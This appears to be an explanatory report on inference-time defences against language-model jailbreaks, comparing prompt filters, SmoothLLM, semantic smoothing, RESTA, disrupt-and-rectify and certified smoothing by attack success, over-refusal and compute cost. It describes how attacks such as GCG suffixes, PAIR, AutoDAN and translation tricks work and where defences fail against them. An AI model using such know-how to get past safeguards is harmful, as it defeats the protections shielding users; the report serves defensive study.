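# Repeated-query smoothing, prompt filtering and output moderation for language models: how they work and what they cost

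## What are inference-time safeguards, and how are they measured?

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text in tokens, each often a word or part of a word. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. Companies that offer these models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

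An inference-time safeguard is a protection applied while a trained model is running, which is called inference. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so an operator can add one to a model it did not train and cannot alter, and can replace the safeguard quickly. The main options are screening the user's prompt, running the model several times and combining the results, and checking the answer.

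### One request, three places to act

A prompt filter checks a user's question before it reaches the chatbot's main model, and can block it. The filter may be a simple rule, such as a test for strings that do not look like language. It may also be a guard model, which is a separate model trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe. If the filter blocks the question, the user gets a stock refusal and the main model never runs.

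If the question passes, the main model starts on an answer. Each new token takes one forward pass, or one run of the model over its input, so a 300-token answer takes about 300 passes. At this stage the operator can use smoothing, in which the service makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt, has the model answer each one, and combines the results. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the best-known version, combines the answers by majority vote.

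Output moderation, the last safeguard to run, checks the answer either as the model writes it or once it is complete, and can stop it or replace it with a refusal. A moderator has better evidence than a prompt filter because any harmful content is in the text it checks. But a check on a complete answer cannot start until the model has finished.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of such defences, sorts them along a similar timeline with slightly different boundaries. It groups SmoothLLM with the defences that act after the model answers, because SmoothLLM's verdict comes from comparing answers. The middle category holds methods that inspect the model's internal activity as it runs. These methods need access to the model's internals, which customers who rent a model over the internet don't have.

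### Why operators do not rely on trained refusals

Refusal training makes harmful answers rarer without ruling them out. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, without using a jailbreak. When they asked once, the model gave no harmful answers. They then asked each request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting. A grading model found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, while an informal manual check found one for about 42%. If each try independently has probability p of producing a harmful answer, the probability of getting at least one in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries.

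Models newer than Llama 2 hold up better. But *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, found that attackers still routinely get past models trained specifically to resist attacks. Its figures are for prompt injection, a related attack in which someone plants instructions in text the model will read. Attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time against models released up to mid-2025, and that rate was falling slowly.

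The usual response is to add layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this defence-in-depth, meaning independent, overlapping protections, so that one can still work when another fails. Independence matters because two layers that each miss 10% of attacks let through 1% if their misses are unrelated, but the full 10% if both miss the same prompts.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Leaderboard* that companies hosting their own models usually add layers of safeguards. The resulting protection is very uneven. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on leading models, with requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They found 63 jailbreaks that worked against Grok 4.5 on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one subject area, 18 that did so against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.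 They used the companies' public interfaces, so their results measure refusal training and added safeguards together.

A safeguard that stops one kind of attack may do nothing against another. Some attackers use a computer search to tune a string of gibberish that makes the model comply when added to the prompt. Others reword the request in ordinary language that hides its purpose or makes it seem acceptable. Others spread the request over several turns of a conversation so that no single message looks alarming.

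### Measuring protection and cost

The standard measure of protection is the attack success rate: the share of attack prompts that end in a harmful answer reaching the user. Someone has to decide which answers are harmful, and the rule or model that does so is the judge. Robey and colleagues write the judge as a function JB, which gives 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. For n attack prompts P₁ to Pₙ,

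attack success rate = (1/n) × [JB(answer to P₁) + … + JB(answer to Pₙ)].

Smoothing is random, so the same attack prompt may fail on one attempt and succeed on another. For such defences, Robey and colleagues also use the defence success probability, which is the chance that the defended system returns a harmless answer to a given attack prompt.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. It captures only part of over-refusal, which is any refusal of a harmless request, because the model may also refuse some of these requests itself. Latency is the time the user waits. Compute use is the total amount of computation, whether or not the user notices it.

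The table below shows these measures for 100 harmful requests, all written as attacks, and 1,000 harmless ones. The figures are invented. The filter and the smoothing defence have the same error rates so that only their costs differ.

| Set-up | Harmful answers reaching the user | Attack success rate | Harmless requests blocked | False positive rate | Answers the main model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
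| No safeguard | 40 of 100 | 40% | 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 1,100 |
| Prompt filter | 10 of 100 | 10% | 30 of 1,000 | 3% | 1,000 |
| Smoothing, ten copies | 10 of 100 | 10% | 30 of 1,000 | 3% | 11,000 |
| Refuse everything | 0 of 100 | 0% | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 0 |

With no safeguard, the model refuses 60 of the 100 attacks. Suppose the filter blocks 70 attacks: 30 of the 40 that would have worked, and 40 that the model would have refused anyway. Its maker could accurately say that it catches 70% of attacks, but it prevents only 30 harmful answers. For this reason, Wang and colleagues report the share of attacks that get past the guardrail (30% in this example) separately from the attack success rate (10%). Attacks are also far more common in the table than in ordinary traffic, which matters when weighing the blocked requests against the harm prevented.

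If every answer is 300 tokens long, the undefended model needs 330,000 forward passes. With the filter it needs 300,000, plus 1,100 passes through the filter itself if that is a small classifier that needs only one pass per prompt. Smoothing needs 3.3 million. These counts are rough because a pass takes more computation in a larger model or over a longer text, but those differences are too small to close the gap between the two defences.

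Response time can grow more slowly than the number of queries. When Robey and colleagues timed SmoothLLM on two open models, increasing the number of altered copies from two to ten raised the time per prompt from 3.66 to 4.21 seconds on one model and from 3.30 to 4.36 on the other. Presumably the hardware processed the copies in parallel. The user hardly notices the difference, but the operator still pays to generate ten answers. A prompt filter can shorten the average wait, because a blocked prompt needs no answer from the main model.

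Success rates from different studies are often not comparable, even when the definition looks the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack was scored on the best of 392 answers per request, and the second on a single answer. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the scores are little evidence of which attack is stronger. Test sets also vary. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues found that one widely used collection of "harmful" requests includes one for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly any policy would forbid a model to give.

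### Four requirements for a defence

The system in the last row of the table never answers, so its attack success rate is zero, but it is useless. Any defence can improve its score by refusing more. Robey and colleagues make the same point about a defence that never produces output, and they set out four requirements that a defence should meet together.

Attack mitigation means the defence works both in experiments and provably, including against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it. Non-conservatism means the system still produces useful text for ordinary users. Efficiency means no retraining and as few extra queries to the model as possible. Compatibility means the defence works with any model, including one the operator can reach only through another company's interface.

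The list was published with a new defence and suits it, since a wrapper that only sends queries to a model is almost guaranteed to be compatible. It also sets no thresholds. It is still a reasonable yardstick for smoothing, filters and output moderation, because it covers a safeguard's drawbacks as well as its protection. However, one of the four criteria needs to be split in two, because a safeguard can fail ordinary users either by blocking their requests or by giving them worse answers. Wang and colleagues measure blocking by counting the harmless prompts that a guardrail stops, while Robey and colleagues measure answer quality by testing the defended model on ordinary benchmark tasks. Smoothing might block no one and still make answers worse, because the model reads a damaged copy of the question.

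### Judges and their errors

All the success rates above depend on a judge, and many early results used a very crude one, the keyword judge. It searches an answer for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Robey and colleagues used a keyword judge in their tests of gibberish attacks, with a list of 13 phrases for open models.

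However, an answer can avoid refusing without helping anyone. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models and scored the results in several ways. One attack translated each request into four languages for which models have little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% according to the keyword judge, the highest of the eight, but 2.7% according to the researchers' model judge, the lowest. The model judge scored answers on whether they refused and how specific and convincing they were. When the researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Across all eight attacks, the average success rate was 68.3% with the keyword judge and 26.8% with the model judge.

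Keyword scoring can also undercount successful attacks, since a model may apologise and then comply. For one persuasion-based attack, Nguyen and colleagues report a success rate of 92% by keyword and 100% by the model judge on the same target. Applying a fixed discount to keyword scores therefore won't correct them.

Robey and colleagues noticed that when smoothing altered too many characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Several judges, including their keyword judge, count that harmless reply as a jailbreak, so some of the apparent failures of heavy smoothing are judging errors.

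Model judges do better, but researchers disagree about how much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with human labels on 6,642 answers to attack prompts. On a balanced subset, their accuracy was close to the 50% that guessing would give. Combining the judges did not fix this, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label. However, the sample held only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, and people agreed with that judge on just 1,437 of them. Plain refusals, which any judge gets right, were mostly missing. The study shows that judges are poor on hard cases, but it probably understates their accuracy on a normal mix of answers.

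Timm and colleagues got a much better result by having a model score each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and counting a jailbreak only if all three scores passed a threshold. On 600 answers, the method's verdicts matched human labels 89.0% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula that links such errors to published scores. Let a be the true attack success rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average the reported rate is

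t × a + f × (1 − a).

In their example, two systems both give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The first system still scores 46% and the second 60% if the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones on the first, against 90% and 30% on the second. A safeguard that changes the style of a model's answers could therefore shift its own score without making anyone safer.

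By this formula, judge errors matter most when a defence works well. With the error rates that Timm and colleagues measured, a true attack success rate of 40% would appear as about 32%, and a true rate of 2% would appear as 3.8%. More than half of the "jailbreaks" behind that 3.8% would be harmless answers. If two defences both have measured attack success rates of a few per cent, the difference between them may come entirely from the judge's errors.

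## How does querying a model with altered copies of a prompt stop attacks?

A language model can usually still answer an ordinary question that has a few wrong letters in it, but a few random changes often disable an attack that uses a string of gibberish tuned character by character by a computer search. Smoothing therefore makes a few random changes to every prompt before the model reads it. The changes to a single copy may miss the characters that matter, so smoothing uses several altered copies and takes a vote among the responses.

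SmoothLLM's designers had one attack mainly in mind: GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds a gibberish suffix to a harmful request.

### SmoothLLM step by step

The operator chooses the number of copies, N, and the percentage of characters to change, q. Robey and colleagues define the rest as follows:

1. Make N copies of the user's prompt.
2. Change q% of the characters in each copy, choosing at random and separately for each copy.
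3. Have the model answer every copy.
4. Have the judge mark each answer 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless).
5. Take a vote. If more than half of the marks are 1, the verdict is 1. Otherwise it is 0, so a tie counts as safe.
6. Return one answer, picked at random from those whose mark matches the verdict.

There are three ways to change the characters. An insertion adds a random character after each chosen character. A swap replaces each chosen character with a random one. A patch overwrites an unbroken run of characters that makes up q% of the prompt. The new characters come from a set of 100 letters, digits, punctuation marks and whitespace characters.

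SmoothLLM cannot locate the suffix, so it changes characters throughout the prompt. The average GCG prompt against Llama 2 was 168 characters long, including a 96-character suffix. At q = 10, SmoothLLM swaps 16 characters in each copy, about nine in the suffix and seven in the request.

The last step returns an answer marked harmful when the verdict is 1, which makes sense only with a crude judge. The keyword judge gives a 1 to any answer without a stock refusal phrase, including good answers to harmless questions, which the user should receive. With that judge, the vote decides whether to answer or refuse. An operator whose judge could reliably recognise harmful text would have no reason to return an answer marked 1, and could use output moderation, checking a single answer instead of generating ten.

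### Results on the models of 2023

The smallest version uses two copies, which takes one more query than an undefended model needs. Robey and colleagues tested this version at q = 10 on Llama 2 and on Vicuna, an open chat model built from Llama. The table gives the success rate of the GCG attack.

| Model | No defence | Insertions | Swaps | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
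| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

With swaps and more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both models.

However, the headline results are only for the combination of N and q that worked best among those Robey and colleagues tried. They also report that changing 10% of the characters in a suffix is enough to bring GCG's success rate below 1%, which can't be true of single copies. With two copies, the defence fails only if both answers are harmful, so if it fails on 13.9% of prompts, single copies must fail at least that often. Judging by the appendix, the below-1% figure seems to come from running the whole defence, with up to ten copies.

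SmoothLLM was less effective against readable attacks, because a persuasive prompt still works with a few letters wrong. Robey and colleagues used PAIR, in which a second language model writes a persuasive prompt and revises it until the target complies. With ten copies and q = 5, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 50% to 25% on GPT-4 and from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5. At the same settings, it cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 1%.

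Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of GCG, which did no better than the ordinary one, but the test was limited. GCG relies on calculating how small changes in the input affect the output, and SmoothLLM's random changes and vote block that calculation. The researchers therefore attacked a stand-in that altered tokens instead of characters, then tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. An attacker who only submits prompts and reads the answers, as PAIR does, doesn't need the calculation.

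In their preprint, Robey and colleagues described these results as the state of the art. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they claimed only "improved robustness".

### The arithmetic of the vote

Take one attack prompt, and let α be the probability that a single altered copy of it gets a harmless answer. The service alters each copy independently, so the number of harmless answers behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The probability of exactly t harmless answers is

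C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t),

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The defence succeeds if at least half of the answers are harmless. Adding up those cases gives the formula that Robey and colleagues derive:

defence success probability = the sum, for t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N, of C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t).

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up". With ten copies, t runs from 5 to 10. The table shows what the formula gives.

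| Safety of one copy (α) | 2 copies | 3 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.510 | 0.216 | 0.150 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.588 |
| 0.7 | 0.910 | 0.784 | 0.953 | 0.983 |
| 0.8 | 0.960 | 0.896 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

Voting over many altered copies makes the more likely outcome even more likely. If each copy has an 80% chance of being safe, a vote over ten copies gives a safe result 99.4% of the time. If each has only a 30% chance, the vote gives a safe result just 15.0% of the time, so using a single altered copy would be safer. The break-even point for ten copies is an α of about 0.42, which is below one half because ties count as safe.

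This probably explains much of the weak result against PAIR on Vicuna. α is likely to be low for many readable attacks, and adding more copies won't stop an attack if most of its altered copies still succeed. The operator would have to alter the copies more, or differently.

Under the tie rule, one safe answer out of two is enough to stop an attack, so two copies protect better than one at every α strictly between 0 and 1, and better than three in every row of the table. Floyed (2024), in *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm*, part of a later toolkit, sets three copies as the default, which takes more queries than two and protects less against attacks.

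The main benefit of using more than two altered copies is fewer wrongful refusals of harmless questions. Suppose the judge looks only for refusals, and the model refuses each altered copy of a harmless question 10% of the time. With two copies, a single refusal decides the vote, so the user gets a refusal 19% of the time. This falls to 2.8% with three copies and 0.2% with ten. Ten copies also protect against attacks better than two when α is 0.7 or more, but worse when it is 0.5 or less.

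All of this assumes that α is known. In practice α differs from prompt to prompt, and an operator can't measure it for an attack that hasn't happened yet. Robey and colleagues avoid this problem in their certificate by assuming that a suffix fails once a set number of its characters have changed.

### What smoothing does to ordinary answers

The vote settles whether to answer, but the user still receives an answer to a damaged copy of the question.

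Robey and colleagues measured the damage to ordinary answers partly with PIQA, a test of physical common sense. At q = 5 with 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with patches, which leave most of the question intact, and to 64.3% with swaps. Each PIQA question has two options, so guessing scores 50%, and swaps removed almost half of the model's lead over guessing. Patches reduce accuracy less, but they are also the weakest of the three types of alteration against GCG.

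Using fewer copies lowered accuracy further. With swaps at q = 5, Llama 2 scored 55.1% with two copies. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, its score fell from 33.8% to 24.8% with 20 copies, which is no better than guessing. Robey and colleagues describe the scores on this test as close to the undefended ones, but that seems generous.

The loss is larger when a request contains exact instructions. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) gave Vicuna requests with checkable requirements, such as writing a film review entirely in lower case. Its answers met the requirements 46.8% of the time without a defence and 18.7% of the time with SmoothLLM's swaps. Robey is also an author of that paper, so the test did not come from a rival group.

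An operator can reduce the damage by lowering q. At q = 2 with 20 copies, Llama 2 scored 69.2% on PIQA with swaps and 72.6% with patches. But this also lowers α, and the vote magnifies that drop.

### Computing cost and waiting time

Going from two copies to ten added about a second or less to SmoothLLM's time per prompt, because the code that Robey and colleagues released sends up to 64 copies to the model in one batch, so all ten run in parallel.

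Batching saves time because a graphics processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each new token, and with a single prompt this fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. With a batch, the processor applies each fetched weight to every copy, so the extra copies use computing capacity that would otherwise be idle.

A busy service has little idle capacity, because it already batches requests from different users. If a processor can handle 64 answers at a time, it serves 64 users without smoothing but only six when each prompt needs ten copies. The operator has to buy roughly ten times as many processors or make users wait. The published times don't include this effect, because the test script handles one prompt at a time, so the copies don't compete with other users' requests.

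The script also stops answers at about 100 tokens. Robey and colleagues measured a little over four seconds per prompt with ten copies, and at that speed a 1,000-token answer would take more than 40 seconds to appear. Chat services normally display an answer as the model writes it, but SmoothLLM cannot display anything until the judge has marked the answers and the vote is over.

An operator could save some computation by stopping early, since five safe answers out of ten already settle the vote. But the copies would then have to run one after another or in small groups, which makes the response slower.

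Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker bears most of the computational burden. GCG needs about 256,000 queries and 90 minutes or more to produce one suffix, and SmoothLLM defeats it with 20 queries or fewer. But the attacker can run GCG once and submit the resulting prompt repeatedly, while the operator has to run the extra queries on every request, nearly all of which come from people who aren't attacking anything.

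### Rewriting the prompt

Semantic smoothing also queries the model with altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote, but it rewrites each copy instead of scrambling its letters. Ji and colleagues use seven operations: correcting spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing, and reformatting. The model itself does the rewriting, so each copy takes two calls, one to rewrite the prompt and one to answer it.

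Rewriting a prompt can stop attacks that still work after spelling errors are added. A readable jailbreak often wraps a harmful request in a story. A summary may drop the story and leave only the request, which the model then refuses.

Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 successful GCG prompts and sorted the results by hand. In 83 cases, the gibberish suffix became a readable instruction, such as a request for a cheerful tone or a particular format. In the other 17, it disappeared or fitted no category. They then showed people two paraphrased attacks and the model's answer to one of the originals. People matched the answer to the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So at least some GCG suffixes carry a meaning that affects the model's answer, and paraphrasing may put the attack into readable words instead of removing it.

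The operations differ in how well they stop attacks and how much they worsen ordinary answers. Summarising every copy cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 100% to 28%, but it also lowered the share of ordinary answers that a grading model rated above a fixed reference answer, from 86.9% to 63.1%. Correcting the spelling lowered that share only to 81.9%, but PAIR still succeeded 52% of the time. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small selector to choose operations for each prompt. After training, it chose summaries and reformatting more often for attacks, and spelling and tense changes more often for harmless requests.

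The selector accounts for most of the improvement. With operations chosen at random, PAIR succeeded on 44% of requests, only slightly below its 46% against SmoothLLM's swaps. With the selector, it succeeded on 20%, and the preference share was 84.4%, close to the undefended model's. The selector was trained on other GCG and PAIR prompts, so this result may overstate how well it works. But it also helped against AutoDAN, an attack absent from the training data that evolves handwritten jailbreaks by trial and error. AutoDAN succeeded on 26% of requests with the selector and 44% with random choices.

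Those attackers had prepared their prompts against the undefended model. When they worked directly against the defended one, PAIR succeeded on 34% of requests, compared with 76% on the undefended Vicuna in the same test, and AutoDAN succeeded on 42%, compared with 90%. Semantic smoothing still roughly halves the success rate of attackers who adapt to it, but many of their attacks still succeed.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the defence requires more computation and depends heavily on the model it protects. Even a weak model has to rewrite the prompt itself and recognise the harmful request once the disguise is gone.

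### Adding noise inside the model

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes RESTA, a method that avoids most of the extra computation by voting only on the opening of the answer. RESTA changes the prompt at a later stage than SmoothLLM does, after the model has converted each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. RESTA makes ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and adds random noise to each. These small changes are meant to disrupt a finely tuned attack while leaving the meaning mostly intact.

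The model then generates a single answer from all ten copies. At each step, it predicts the next token for each copy, and the most common prediction is added to all ten. After 20 tokens, the voting stops and the model finishes the answer from the original, noise-free prompt. This works because a model that has begun with a refusal usually continues to refuse. RESTA doesn't need a judge or a second model to rewrite anything.

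For a 300-token answer, the first 20 tokens take 200 forward passes and the remaining 280 take one each, for a total of 480. SmoothLLM with ten copies takes 3,000. The service can also start displaying the answer almost immediately.

Hase and colleagues compared SmoothLLM and RESTA on Vicuna. Without a defence, the PAIR attack succeeded on 84.1% of its stored prompts, and the model fully met the requirements of 47% of instructions. SmoothLLM, with ten copies and 10% of characters swapped, lowered these figures to 65.8% and 24%. RESTA lowered them to 50% and 44.4% with light noise, and to 30.4% and 27.5% with heavier noise.

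To see which part of the design mattered, Hase and colleagues also combined RESTA's voting with SmoothLLM's character changes. GCG succeeded on 44% of requests against this hybrid, compared with 9% against RESTA at one of its noise levels, and the hybrid's answers were also worse. Much of RESTA's advantage therefore comes from the noise on the embeddings. The comparison favours RESTA in one respect, because they picked its type and level of noise separately for different attacks and models, while SmoothLLM ran at one default setting. An operator would have to choose the noise without knowing which attack was coming.

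Unlike SmoothLLM, RESTA needs access to the model's embeddings, so customers who rent a model can't use it. It also leaves everything after the twentieth token of the answer unprotected. Hase and colleagues tested it only on stored attacks made against undefended models. An adaptive attacker would presumably look for prompts whose answers start harmlessly and turn harmful later.

### Answering the original prompt

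If damaged copies produce poor answers, a service could use them only for the vote and then answer the original prompt. Robey and colleagues tried a similar variant of SmoothLLM. They raised the voting threshold to (N − 1)/N, so the verdict is 1 only if all N answers are harmful. If the verdict is 0, the service returns the model's answer to the unaltered prompt.

As printed, this rule removes the protection. Suppose a GCG prompt gets a harmful answer from the undefended model, but the model refuses nine of the ten altered copies. The verdict is 0, so the service submits the original prompt and returns the harmful answer to the user. If all ten copies succeed, the verdict is 1 and the user gets one of those harmful answers.

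The reported results do not fit the printed rule. On Vicuna, the variant cut the success rate of GCG from 58% to 0% and of PAIR from 82% to 43%, while the model followed instructions as well as it did undefended. Under the printed rule, GCG's success rate would have stayed near 58%, so the experiments must have used a different rule. That rule isn't in the released code, which contains only the simple majority vote and always returns an answer to an altered copy.

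The likely correction is to answer the original prompt only if the model answered the altered copies. The judge then has to separate answers from refusals. A judge that scores harmfulness gives a 0 both to a refusal and to a good answer to a harmless question. It therefore can't distinguish an ordinary question, which the system should answer, from an attack whose copies the model refused, which the system should also refuse.

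### Damaging the prompt and then repairing it

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that damages each copy of the prompt by changing characters or whole words, then repairs it with one of the seven operations from semantic smoothing. The model answers the repaired copies, and a judge marks each response as an acceptance or a refusal. If more than half are acceptances, the service answers the original prompt. Otherwise, it returns one of the refusals.

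The repair stage addresses a weakness of SmoothLLM. Models have seen little scrambled text in training, so their responses to it are hard to predict. Lin and colleagues argue that the repair restores the question without restoring the attack, because the damage is local while the rewriting starts from the meaning of the whole prompt. Their examples support this, since the repaired prompts read quite differently from the originals.

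The method chooses at random between changing characters and changing words because each works better against a different attack, and an operator doesn't know which attack to expect. In tests with ten copies, character changes cut GCG's success rate from 95% to between 3% and 10%, while word changes left it between 17% and 26%. Word changes worked better against PAIR, lowering its success rate to between 50% and 60%, while character changes left it at 72% or more.

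The table compares the defences on Vicuna. The pass counts assume ten copies, a 60-token prompt and a 300-token answer, and they exclude the judge. Lin and colleagues tested every defence except RESTA, which Hase and colleagues tested on a larger version of Vicuna. Semantic smoothing and disrupt-and-rectify both use a trained selector in this table.

| Defence | Forward passes | PAIR attack success, before and after | Instruction-following score, before and after |
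|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 3,000 | 98% to 52% | 38.1% to 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 3,600 | 98% to 22% | 38.1% to 35.4% |
| RESTA, light noise | 480 | 84.1% to 50% | 47% to 44.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 3,900 | 98% to 20% | 38.1% to 36.7% |

Disrupt-and-rectify is clearly better than SmoothLLM and only slightly better than semantic smoothing. The PAIR success rates that Lin and colleagues report are all even numbers, so they probably used 50 test prompts. If so, the gap between 22% with semantic smoothing and 20% with disrupt-and-rectify is a single prompt. The gap is wider on GPT-3.5, where PAIR's success rate fell from 56% to 24% with semantic smoothing and to 12% with disrupt-and-rectify. When PAIR was run directly against the defended model, it succeeded 22% of the time on Vicuna and 16% on GPT-3.5 with disrupt-and-rectify, compared with 60% and 40% with SmoothLLM.

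All four models in the 2026 paper came out in 2024 or earlier. Results on the most recent, Qwen2.5, give some reason for caution about the original method, SmoothLLM. GCG succeeded against Qwen2.5 only 19.4% of the time with no defence, and SmoothLLM lowered that to 12.0%, a much smaller drop than on Llama 2. Disrupt-and-rectify lowered it to 1.0%.

The running times also look different from those for SmoothLLM. Lin and colleagues report 0.7 seconds with one copy, 1.6 with two and 7.7 with ten. The elevenfold increase from one copy to ten is about what you would expect if the copies ran one after another, though they say the overhead isn't significant. They suggest two copies as a light setting, which kept GCG's success rate at 1.0% or less on Llama 2. They give no two-copy results for PAIR, which is harder for smoothing to stop.

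The word "guaranteed" in the title refers to a condition on α. Lin and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. To make the vote succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, they require

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

For ten copies and 95% success, ε is 0.05 and the Hoeffding condition is α ≥ 0.89. The exact binomial formula requires an α of only about 0.70, although Lin and colleagues call the Hoeffding bound tight. With fewer than six copies, the Hoeffding condition requires an α above 1, which is impossible, so it gives no guarantee for their own two-copy setting. The exact formula gives 95% success with two copies once α reaches about 0.78. Hoeffding's inequality is useful when the exact distribution is unknown or awkward to compute, but here the exact formula for ten copies is a sum of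 just six terms.

Lin and colleagues then translate the condition into a minimum amount of damage, q. They assume that α rises by at least a fixed amount, L, for each unit of q, and call L a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant normally sets a maximum rate of change, but L is a minimum rate. This minimum is a separate assumption about how attacks break, and an attacker has an incentive to look for prompts that violate it.

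## What do certified defences guarantee, and how many model calls do they need?

A certificate is a proof that a defence holds against every attack within a stated limit, under stated assumptions. The limit is usually a size, such as 20 added tokens. A new attack method doesn't help an attacker who stays within the limit, because the proof already covers every string they could use. Many certificates take thousands of model runs per input. Others need fewer because they assume something about how attacks behave, and their guarantee holds only if that assumption is true.

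### Randomised smoothing for images

SmoothLLM adapts randomised smoothing, a method best known from a 2019 paper on image classifiers by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter. An image classifier assigns a label such as "cat", and an attacker tries to change the label by altering the pixels slightly. Smoothing adds random noise to every pixel, runs the classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with typical size σ.

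The size of an attack, δ, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If δ is small compared with σ, most noisy copies of the attacked image could equally have come from the original. The classifier gives a noisy copy the same label whichever image it came from, so the attack can't much change the share of copies with each label.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, restate the exact bound. If a share p of the original's noisy copies get the top label, the share for the attacked image is at least

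Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which is true for every attack smaller than

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, r is 0.64 when σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9. The bound holds for the worst possible classifier with that value of p, so it applies to any model and any way of choosing the pixels.

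An operator needs many runs to estimate p, and the certificate has to use a cautious lower limit on p because the estimate comes from a sample. If all n noisy copies get the same label, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n).

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on p | Certified distance at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | under 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
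| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |

Ten copies, a common setting for SmoothLLM, would prove almost nothing in this way, even if they all gave the same result. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) used 2,000 runs per photograph, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. They certified 70% of the photographs against changes of up to 0.14.

### Why text needs a different kind of noise

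Words are discrete, so a defence cannot add a small amount of numerical noise to them. Attackers also insert text, which changes the prompt's length, so a distance that compares two inputs position by position no longer works. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore deletes tokens at random instead of adding noise.

Insertions are the simplest case for showing why this works. If an attacker inserts r tokens and the smoothing deletes each token with probability ψ, it deletes all the inserted tokens with probability ψ^r, leaving a randomly shortened copy of the original. So if a share p of the original's shortened copies get the right label, at least ψ^r × p of the attacked text's copies do too. With 90% deletion and p = 0.99, the right label keeps its majority against up to six inserted tokens. With 50% deletion, its majority isn't guaranteed against even one. The full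 certificate of Huang and colleagues also covers attackers who delete or replace tokens, although the smoothing only deletes them.

AdaptDel sets the deletion rate according to the length of the text, because deleting 90% of the words may leave enough of a news article to identify its topic but almost nothing of a one-line question. Varying the rate makes the proof harder. An attacker who inserts tokens also changes the rate, so the bound has to compare two texts shortened at different rates.

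Huang and colleagues report that the median certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than earlier methods did. The number of edits covered probably increases only modestly. In a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, allowing one more replacement multiplies the number of possible texts by about ten million, so four or five more edits would account for the increase.

These results are for classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. A chatbot's answers rarely match word for word, so they can't be counted directly the way labels can. Certificates against jailbreaks therefore either reduce each answer to "harmful" or "harmless", or cover a prompt filter instead of the chatbot.

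### SmoothLLM's certificate

SmoothLLM's certificate uses α, the chance that one altered copy gets a harmless answer. Robey and colleagues derive α from an assumption about the attack instead of estimating it by sampling. They call a suffix k-unstable if the attack succeeds if and only if fewer than k of the suffix's characters have changed. α is then the probability that the random changes alter at least k of the suffix's characters.

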